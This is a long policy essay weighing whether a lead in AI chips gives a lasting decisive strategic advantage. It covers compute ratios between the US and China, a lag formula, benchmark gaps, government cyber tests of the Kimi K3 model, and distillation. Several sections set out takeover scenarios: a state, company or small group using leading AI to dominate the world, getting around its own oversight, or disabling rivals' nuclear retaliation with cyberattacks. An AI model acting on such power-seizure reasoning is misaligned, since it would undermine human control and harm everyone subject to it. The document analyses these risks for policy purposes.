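# Whether a lead in AI compute gives a lasting decisive strategic advantage

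## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Companies build and run artificial intelligence (AI) on specialised chips, and a few companies and countries have far more of these chips than anyone else. Some people who write about AI policy, especially in the United States, think that such a stock of chips could decide who runs the world. They argue that more chips give better AI, better AI speeds up research (including research on AI itself), and whoever gets far enough ahead can dictate terms to everyone else. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the leading side could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage", and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) collects several similar statements. Other analysts expect espionage to wipe out any such advantage soon after somebody gains it, according to *Superintelligence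 and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

### What the chips do

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights start out random. In training, the developer's chips run the model on huge amounts of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the target, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. The trained weights are stored in a file. Producing that file can take months and a great deal of money, but copying it is about as hard as copying any other large file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Some developers put the file online for anyone to download, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model.

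Compute is the processing power used to develop and run AI models. Running a trained model is called inference. Every answer takes some computation, so the number of chips a company has limits how many customers it can serve or how many copies of the model it can run on its own tasks. Developers also use chips for experiments. They try an idea on a small model, then perhaps on a larger one, and drop most ideas along the way.

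Experiments use a lot of compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of models it released. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 23% and 12%. The rest went to things like experiments, generating training data, and models that were never released. A follower who can see which ideas worked can skip some of the experiments that failed. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, so it is unclear how much followers save. Serving users also takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split about evenly between inference and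 research and development.

### Leads in chips and leads in capability

A compute lead is the ratio of one party's compute to another's. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China at nine to one, and Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly seven to one. But a ratio between countries is a poor guide to the gaps between companies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to compute equivalent to 1.74 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Google DeepMind had 1.58 million on the same measure, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's lab about a million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. OpenAI's lead over its nearest competitor was thus about 10%, well inside the error of the estimates, and even SpaceXAI, in fifth place, had more than a third as much compute as OpenAI. These figures include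 rented compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

A capability lead means having AI that can do more than a rival's, and people usually measure it by the time the rival needs to catch up. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier (the most capable models in existence) by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Wang puts the gap at six to nine months. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive with long experience in China, thinks it has shrunk to two or three months (*Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*). On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models, which anyone may copy, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Such an index can cover only models that outsiders can test, so a company that keeps its best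 model to itself is further ahead than the index shows.

A sevenfold or ninefold lead in chips therefore goes together with a lead in capability of well under a year. A lead is durable when rivals cannot close it in the time the leader needs to use it, so whether this one is durable depends on what the leader wants to do. Seven months might be plenty for breaking into a rival's computer networks but would be far too short for building a new navy.

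### What makes an advantage decisive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A project has such an advantage when its level of "technological and other advantages" is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Bostrom had in mind a single project that builds AI, while *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the definition to any actor, whether a state or a company. The level of advantage required changes over time. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that weapons that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. The power to destroy much of the world is also not enough, since more than one country could do that with nuclear weapons without being able to rule the world.

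In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace (2014) distinguishes having a decisive strategic advantage from using it. The holder might or might not go on to form a singleton, Bostrom's word for one global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major coordination problems.

A decisive strategic advantage is easy to confuse with market dominance or with AI that outperforms humanity. A company could sell all the AI in the world and still pay its taxes and obey the courts. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who joined the discussion of Grace's summary, thought a dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to succeed in taking everyone else's. Grace adds that AI could outperform all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage if its many copies worked for many different owners.

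Military superiority also falls short of a decisive strategic advantage. A country can be stronger than another in every branch of arms and still not dare to attack it, because the other could answer with nuclear weapons. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, therefore seems too quick to equate Bostrom's idea with the "robust military superiority" that Amodei has called for democratic countries to achieve through AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) is more exact about what it calls a decisive military advantage. AI would have to increase a state's military power so rapidly that other states could neither match it in time nor interfere, and it would have to undermine their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

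A first-mover advantage is weaker still. It is whatever a company or country gains by being early, such as customers and profits, and imitators tend to reduce it. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) distinguishes such temporary gains from a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer contest it.

History has examples of leads that were large, or lasting, or decisive, without being all of these at once. After 1945 the United States alone had nuclear weapons, about as large a lead in weaponry as one can imagine, and as Graylin notes it lasted four years. In Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq American forces were stronger than their opponents for years on end, and on Mateusz's reading the United States failed in all three. The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru went the other way. Cortés and Pizarro each had a few hundred men, unfamiliar weapons and the benefit of surprise,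 which does not keep. They used it to take rulers hostage and win local allies, and Spain then governed both countries for about three centuries. (Commenters on Grace's summary disagreed about how much credit technology deserves, since European diseases and large numbers of local rebels did much of the work.)

### The claim in four premises

Written out, the claim that a compute lead gives a lasting decisive strategic advantage needs the following:

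1. More chips give better AI, or more AI at work, or both.
2. Followers cannot close the gap by cheaper routes.
3. The lead lasts or grows.
4. The leader can turn it into overwhelming power before it fades or rivals respond.

Fairly strong evidence links more chips to better AI. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress at the frontier mainly to training compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared by all developers made compute 7.5 times as efficient. But the same paper reports that the compute developers need to reach a given capability differs by a factor of up to 61. That is much wider than nine to one, so a follower with unusually good methods could in principle offset a large shortage of chips. Parrack emphasizes the quantity of AI as well as its quality, because more chips mean more AI researchers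 running more experiments in parallel, and more AI workers in the economy and, if needed, the military.

Many sceptics start from the ways a follower can catch up without matching the leader's compute. It can train its own model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation), find methods that need less compute, or steal the weights. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes what it calls the "durable lead assumption", the belief that a temporary advantage in speed becomes a permanent position, and points first to the rapid improvement in computational efficiency. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from stealing a model.

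The proponents whom Amadori and colleagues describe expect AI to take over most AI research. The developer with the best AI would then also improve its AI fastest, so even a small lead would grow faster and faster. These proponents expect the leader then to acquire weapons that others cannot counter, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation or missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear strike.

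Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being one step ahead would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage. If levels of AI capability were numbered, a leader at level 30 might be able to dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A rival who expects to be dominated also has a strong motive to sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres first.

Because the claim needs all four premises, moderate doubts about each produce a large doubt about the whole. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a 24% chance. These percentages are only illustrative, and how demanding each premise is depends on the scenario. For example, a leader who could disarm everyone else within weeks would need a lead of only weeks.

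### Who would hold the advantage

A state, a company or a small group inside either could hold the advantage, and each would face different opponents. A state would have to overpower other states, some of which have nuclear weapons and many of which could form a coalition. A company would face its competitors and its own government, which has police, courts and an army. If the company rents its chips, it also depends on the chips' owners.

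An actor that starts out larger needs a smaller productivity gain to dominate. According to Grace's summary, Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain to outcompete the rest of the world. AI companies have grown since then. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and by Christiano's arithmetic a company with a budget of that size would need a 200-fold gain. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output, as the United States roughly does, would need only a threefold gain to match everyone else combined, if their output stayed the same. Output is not the same as power, but by this measure a large state starts much closer to domination than any company does.

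A small group might need the fewest resources to gain an advantage, though it also has the fewest of its own. Grace distinguishes the people who work on a project from the people who control it, and thousands of engineers may answer to a handful of executives or officials. That handful would first have to get past colleagues, boards and lawful superiors. If they succeeded, they would gain whatever lead the organisation had. Katzke and Futerman warn that AI strong enough to give a state the advantage over other states would also give the people who control the AI unprecedented power at home.

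### Diffusion or compounding

Those who expect diffusion think that trade, imitation and theft spread each advance quickly enough to keep several rivals close behind the leader. Daniel Kokotajlo paraphrases and disputes this view in AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. Others expect compounding. They think that past some point, each gain helps the leader reach the next one faster than others can follow, so a modest early lead widens until nobody can close it.

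The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and some proposals would restrict these chips to very few holders. If the four premises hold, these policies help determine who could dominate whom. If any of them fails, they may provide a few months of lead while, as Graylin argues, pushing China to build its own chips sooner.

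## How many months of lead a larger stock of chips buys

If American and Chinese developers differed only in how many chips they could use, a tenfold advantage would put the Americans about 11 months ahead. Most measured gaps are shorter, ranging from about two months to nine or ten, depending on who measures and how. The first premise seems right about the direction of the effect, since the developers with the best AI all have a great many chips, but those chips have given them a fairly short lead.

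### How large the compute gap is

In late 2026 the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that the five largest American AI developers had about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese ones. It put the national ratio closer to eight to one. Customs records point to a similar ratio. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself.

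Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. The usual method, described in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, is to divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100. Huawei's Ascend 910C comes to about 0.76 on this scale, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 to about 2.5 each. The conversion is crude because it ignores how fast chips can fetch data from memory and pass it to one another, so two stocks with the same total can differ in how much work they get done.

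China publishes no inventory of its chips. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to estimate the computing power of Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI sites in China. From the type, size and number of cooling units on each building, Cottier and Bye estimated how much heat the building could shed, and so how much power the servers inside could draw. They then assumed that Huawei had filled each building with the chips it was selling about four months before the building opened. The result was about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000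 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

The fourteen-to-one ratio compares two sites, and a developer can use several sites at once, so it is compatible with the lower national figures. It does show how little China can yet do with its own chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei makes roughly one twenty-fifth as much AI compute as Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall from just under 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to around 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips.

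China has more compute than Huawei's chips alone could provide because it also has imported chips, many of them smuggled. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI believes this was roughly a third of China's total, which would put the total at around two million. OpenAI alone had access to 1.74 million at the time.

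### Whose chips count

Nobody in the United States can currently put all the country's chips to work on one project, so the national total is not the right number to use for estimating its lead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies use it for their own products or rent it out to many different customers. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers.

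The ratio therefore depends a lot on which developers one compares. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), and OpenAI spent even more. Parrack compares one leading American lab with its Chinese counterpart and gets a ratio of only about 3.5 to one. A government could also change the ratio by decree. If the Chinese government had pooled all of China's chips at the end of 2025, the project would have had slightly more compute than OpenAI, even though China had far less compute than the United States.

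Chinese companies also rent many chips in other countries, which a count based on customs records leaves out of China's stock. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays figures from the South China Morning Post, puts this rented compute at about one million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Adding one million to a stock of two million would reduce a nine-to-one gap to six-to-one, though the real correction is probably smaller because China's own stock has grown since 2025. Access to rented chips is also insecure, since the owner or the owner's government can end the arrangement.

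The compute lead ranges from about 3.5:1 to well over 10:1, depending on which two actors are compared. People who quote a single figure have usually chosen a pair without saying so.

### From a ratio to a number of months

Suppose the leader has R times as much effective compute as the follower, where effective compute means physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Suppose also that effective compute grows by the same factor, g, every year on both sides, and that equal effective compute gives equally good AI. To match what the leader has today, the follower must grow by a factor of R. In T years it grows by a factor of g^T. Setting g^T equal to R and taking logarithms gives

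lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take R = 10 and g = 12. Then ln(10) is 2.30 and ln(12) is 2.48, and the lag is 0.93 years, or about 11 months. With R = 3 it is 1.10 divided by 2.48, which is 0.44 years, or a little over five months.

Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, each doubling of that ratio adds 3.3 months when g is 12, whether it goes from two to four or from 50 to 100. A leader who went from ten times the follower's compute to a hundred times would gain only another 11 months. But a follower who closes most of the gap in chips still lags noticeably.

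The 12 is illustrative. It assumes that the compute behind frontier models grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms make each unit of compute three times as productive each year. Epoch AI's estimates from 2024 were close to this, with training compute growing four to five times a year and the compute needed for a given level of performance halving about every eight months. More recent spending suggests slower growth in physical compute. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. If half of that goes to research and development, as about half of its compute did in 2025, that budget will have grown fivefold from Denain and Wu's estimate of $5 billion for 2024, or a little over twofold a year. A dollar also buys more computation each year, so physical compute might grow threefold a year. With the same threefold gain from algorithms, g would be 9. If algorithms improved sixfold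 a year, it would be 18.

| Leader's advantage in effective compute (R) | Lag if g = 9 | Lag if g = 12 | Lag if g = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.2 months | 2.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 3 | 6.0 months | 5.3 months | 4.6 months |
| 8 | 11.4 months | 10.0 months | 8.6 months |
| 10 | 12.6 months | 11.1 months | 9.6 months |

The result changes little with g within this range, but it would change more if growth slowed a lot. AI companies' capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy. If effective compute grew only fourfold a year, a tenfold advantage would amount to a lead of 20 months. A general slowdown thus gives the leader a longer lead from the same stock of chips, because the follower takes longer to reach the leader's old position.

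The follower's lag stays constant only if both sides grow equally fast. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute today and grows 12-fold a year, while the follower grows eightfold. After a year, the leader has 15 times as much, and the lag has grown from 11 months to 13. If the follower grows 18-fold instead, the ratio falls to 6.7 and the lag to about nine months.

Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence whether the overall compute gap is widening or narrowing. Epoch AI judged that it had probably not changed much through April 2026 and was unlikely to narrow much over the following two or three years. Huawei's difficulties point towards a wider gap, as does revenue, since China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) projects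 a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take hold. The growth in rented compute, which would nearly triple by the end of 2027, points towards a narrower gap.

The formula also leaves out a delay that doesn't depend on R. Even a follower that completely understood a new model on the day of its release would have to train its own, and Epoch AI supposes that the training run might take three months. A follower can shorten this delay by guessing what the leader is doing and starting early, but some of its guesses will be wrong.

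### What the measurements show

Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score. On this index, the gap between Chinese and American models was wide in 2023, narrowest around January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and wider again by late 2025. The gap averaged seven months, which with g at 12 corresponds to an effective compute ratio of about four, well below eight or ten.

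Two things probably explain the shortfall. The best Chinese developers may be less short of chips than the national totals suggest, and Parrack's ratio of 3.5 to one between individual labs would by itself give a lag of six months. Followers also adopt methods that others have shown to work and train on the answers of stronger models. Epoch AI guesses that this is enough to narrow a tenfold gap several-fold without closing it.

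Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, and guesses that o1, OpenAI's model of the same kind, took about 4 × 10^25. For this tenfold difference, the formula gives a lag of 11 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the actual lag at 130 days. Both are reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. This technique brought an unusually large gain, and several other labs had their own versions within months of OpenAI demonstrating it. So the formula is least accurate just after a breakthrough that is easy to reproduce, which is when R1 appeared, and R1 did more than any other model to convince people that chips hardly matter.

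Raschka compares models by their scores on the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. For each major open-weight model, he counts how many days before its weights became public a publicly available proprietary model had first scored at least as high. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, was 95 days behind. It matched proprietary models from April but scored below Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored higher than Fable 5 when its weights came out on November 4, about five months after Fable 5's release. It also matched Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old.

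Governments have tested some of the same models on breaking into computers, the skill for which a lead of a few months might matter most. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 had to attack a simulated corporate network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so in six and seven of ten.

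The difference was larger on a second test, in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 for none. The two institutes call these results preliminary because they ran only a few tests, and they do not convert them into months. They switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the public versions would probably do worse on such tasks. Even so, it would be hard to predict Kimi's result on this test from its 95-day lag on the general index.

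For slightly older models, the gap has been estimated in months. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. This suggests that open-weight models were catching up with the frontier in cyber skills, at least until the summer of 2026.

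### Why the estimates disagree

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* sorts 17 benchmarks by whether outsiders can see the questions, and finds open models four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. A developer can tune its model to a public test, deliberately or by letting the questions into the training data, and followers have a strong incentive to do so because a good score is their best advertisement. If that is the main reason for the difference, the private tests are the better guide and the true lag is nearer nine months than five. Another possible explanation is that the private tests cover skills at which open models are weaker.

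Tests also go out of date. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, recalls that four benchmarks helped define the state of the art in 2023, when Meta's Llama 2 was the first open model to approach the frontier. Strong models now get nearly everything right on many of the older tests, so those tests no longer distinguish between them. Artificial Analysis therefore changes what its main index includes between versions. One change moved Kimi's rank even though the model stayed the same. Raschka used the separate Progress Index to compare models over time on a common scale.

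*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) shows how a trend in a single index can mislead. On Artificial Analysis's main index, the gap between open and closed models had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on December 3, 2026. Dborin did not believe this projection, because the average gap across 18 tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On December 3, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

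Some estimates give the lead in points rather than months. The Next Web (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, although private AI investment in the United States was 23 times China's. A small difference in scores can still represent a long time if scores are rising slowly, as they do when models approach the top of a test. Since January 2026, a gap of eight points between open and closed models on Epoch AI's index has corresponded to four months, while an earlier gap of seven points corresponded to three.

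Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. The best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could, and the length had been doubling every 5.5 months for closed models. With task length in place of compute, the same formula gives a lead of 4.4 months. The open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open models would catch up in about 11 months, but Dborin's example is a reason not to rely on that.

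The measured lag also depends on the date, because it grows by a day every day until the follower releases something new, and then drops suddenly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on November 4 and 93 days behind a month later, though the model hadn't changed. This may also explain an apparent conflict over the winter of 2024–25. *How far behind is open-source AI?* has the gap peaking at nearly ten months in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, while *How far behind are open models?* has it at its smallest in January 2025, with R1. Two releases by one company, a month apart, could produce both results. The two pages do disagree about what came later, since the first has the gap reaching a new low of 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

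Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, though people often use them to compare China with the United States. The two comparisons largely overlap because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison was Amazon's Ergo, which came out on December 1, 2026 and was about six months behind the frontier. Amazon is one of the five largest owners of AI chips in the world, but Ergo was about three months behind the model from Moonshot, which has far fewer chips. Owning chips evidently does little to improve a company's models unless the company also has good researchers and gives them the chips to use.

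These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. Axios reported in November 2026, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones. If a leader withholds its best model for six months and the follower releases everything immediately, a measured lag of three months means a real lag of nine. Chinese developers may have unreleased models too, but Moonshot, at least, seems to publish its weights quickly. It planned to publish those of Kimi K3 within 11 days of the model's release. The measured gaps therefore probably understate the American lead, which at the end of 2026 is likely longer than Raschka's three months, though only a few people at the companies know enough to say by how much.

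### Rivals with similar numbers of chips

The gap between the best-equipped American developers is much smaller than the gap between them and everyone else. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, which the formula converts to a lead of about two months. In October 2026, both companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture that any method of solving 3-SAT, a logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Anthropic reported in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that an internal version of its Claude model had found the core of the answer on October 16 without human help. OpenAI released its own refutation on October 26.

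Computer scientists had worked on 3-SAT for decades, and AIs from Anthropic and OpenAI reached the result in the same month. Anthropic's model produced its idea ten days before OpenAI published, so Anthropic cannot have learned from the announcement that a refutation was possible. One theorem is a small sample, and the two systems may differ more in other fields. Still, this coincidence would be surprising if either company had been a year ahead.

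The leading companies also do not rank in order of their compute. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in Raschka's comparison on December 3, 2026, although OpenAI and Google DeepMind both had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. Better methods, or a different decision about what to release and when, can easily outweigh a 50% difference in chips, but a tenfold difference is harder to outweigh.

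The United States can therefore have a lead over China without any American company having much of a lead over the next one. If a single company is to hold the decisive advantage, the relevant R is about 1.1 or 1.5, and the formula gives a lead of weeks or a couple of months. A government that took control of several of these companies would start from a much larger R.

### How many AI workers the chips can run

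So far the comparison has been between the best model on each side. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the compute policy researcher Lennart Heim focused instead on how many copies each side can run. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought this would matter less than people feared because the United States would still have far more chips to run models on. His argument does not depend on that prediction, which was too optimistic for China judging by Epoch AI's index, where the gap was wider at the end of 2025 than at the beginning.

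Imagine that two countries have the same model and that one has nine times as many chips. If both devote the same share of them to inference, the first can put nine AI programmers, analysts or hackers to work for every one in the second. Parrack points out that the ratio can be higher still. Say that China has one unit of compute and the United States nine. If China spends half a unit on research and the United States matches it, China has half a unit left to run AI workers and the United States has 8.5, which is 17 times as much. (If four American labs each spent half a unit, seven units would remain, for a ratio of 14.)

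Adding workers does not increase output proportionally. Parrack assumes that a 3.5-fold advantage in compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Many jobs in an economy or an army have similar limits. For example, nine times as many AI engineers will not design a missile in a ninth of the time, and they will still need factories to build it.

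Running more copies of a model can also make up for its lower quality in some tasks, but not in others. Kimi K3 completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, ten independent attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success, close to the best American model's success rate in a single attempt. An attacker with plenty of chips and a slightly worse model could therefore do quite well where failed attempts have few consequences. In a real network, failed attempts often alert the defenders, but the simulation had no defenders. On the browser flaws, Kimi never achieved arbitrary code execution, and there is no evidence that more copies would have helped.

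The US has both better models and more chips than China, so the two advantages add up, but the lead in models can disappear faster. One good release can cut a developer's lag by more than four months, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did for Moonshot. A nine-to-one lead in AI workers changes only as fast as countries can buy, build or rent chips, unless the follower finds a way to run its models with much less compute.

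Followers have had some success in making models cheaper to run. Epoch AI suggests that Chinese developers may be aiming for low running costs as much as for the highest capability, and Mozilla found an open-weight model only two points behind Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's index at 30% of the price. If prices reflected the chips needed, a follower using that model could run about three times as many AI workers per chip, and a nine-to-one lead in chips would become a lead of less than three to one in workers. But prices include profit margins, so the real saving is uncertain. The side with nine times the chips can also run the model, since anyone may download it.

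## Training on a stronger model's answers

A follower that is short of chips can leave the discoveries that take the most compute to the leader. It can then train its own model on the leader's model's answers to a great many questions, a method called distillation. If this worked well enough, the second premise would fail, because followers could have each advance soon after the leader began selling it. Distillation probably does reduce the compute a follower needs severalfold. But it works only on models that the leader lets others use, and the follower still has to do much of the training itself.

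### From prompts to a trained model

Developers call the stronger model the teacher and the weaker one the student. Distillation does not replace pre-training, so the student must first learn to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. The developer then collects prompts, which are questions and tasks like those the student should learn to handle. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert puts the usual number of prompts at around a million and thinks that good ones are now often the hardest part to get.

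Next, the developer sends the prompts to the teacher and saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning that led to them. It discards the answers it can tell are wrong and trains the student to predict the rest word by word, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The last step is reinforcement learning, in which the student attempts each task many times, a program checks the results (such as whether code runs or a number is right), and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

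Distillation originally meant only training a student model to match the probability that a teacher model gave to every possible next word. Companies that sell access to a model don't show customers those probabilities, so a rival has only the text to work with, as Lambert explains in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published in his newsletter Interconnects.

Discovering a behaviour takes far more work than copying it from a stronger model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, without any worked examples. The training took 10,400 steps with 512 attempted answers in each, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Early on, most attempts at problems this hard failed, and the model could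 learn little from a failed attempt except that it had failed. A model trained on a stronger model's answers sees a successful solution written out and can learn from every word of it. Its developer also avoids some dead ends, such as the two other training methods that *DeepSeek-R1* lists as unsuccessful.

American developers also buy many solutions written by human experts. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, writes that companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by paying experts in mathematics, medicine or finance to solve tasks and record their reasoning. Beren calls this distilling from humans, and says that Zyphra, the AI company where Beren works, prefers to distil from models because it is vastly cheaper for much the same quality.

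Buying a stronger model's answers to train on can be cheap. In July 2026, Anthropic charged $50 for a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Claude Fable 5's output, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about four billion tokens of answers from its own model R1 to train smaller models. At Fable's price, that much text would cost about $200,000.

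### DeepSeek's students

The R1 experiment is the best public evidence on what a student model learns from a stronger model's answers. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 800,000 samples generated with R1, and did no reinforcement learning on these students. Epoch AI calls this distillation in the strict sense, with access to the teacher's probabilities, but Guo and colleagues describe only fine-tuning on written samples. An outside company with the same text could therefore have done the same.

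| Model | Weights used per token | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen2.5 student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4o (for comparison) | not public | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% |

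MATH-500 contains competition problems, mostly easier than AIME's, and GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The largest student's score was 91% of its teacher's on AIME, 97% on MATH-500 and 87% on GPQA Diamond. This student was not much smaller than R1 by the table's measure, the number of weights used for each token, but R1 has 671 billion weights in total.

The smallest student fell much further short of its teacher, and by more in some subjects than in others. It still beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on both mathematics tests, but it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on GPQA, a science test on which guessing would score 25%. It had learned a way to work through mathematics problems but lacked the knowledge that the science questions require.

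To see whether the teacher was necessary, Guo and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME and 55.0% on GPQA, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6% and 62.1%. On MATH the difference was less than three points. Distillation took less compute and gave better results, at least for a model of this size.

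### How much compute it saves

Epoch AI compared models distilled from R1 with other models, based on the pre-training compute used to train each. Distillation reduced the compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and at least a hundredfold on MATH.

The saving on MATH is so large because the test depends more on working habits than on knowledge. A model that works in steps, checks itself and starts again when something looks wrong can solve most competition problems with the mathematics it learned in pre-training. A few hundred thousand examples are enough to teach those habits, but not a whole subject such as chemistry. A follower can also choose prompts that resemble a particular test, but it can't foresee everything people will want from a model. The teacher's answers don't account for all of the saving on MATH, since reinforcement learning alone took the 32-billion-weight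 model to 91.6%.

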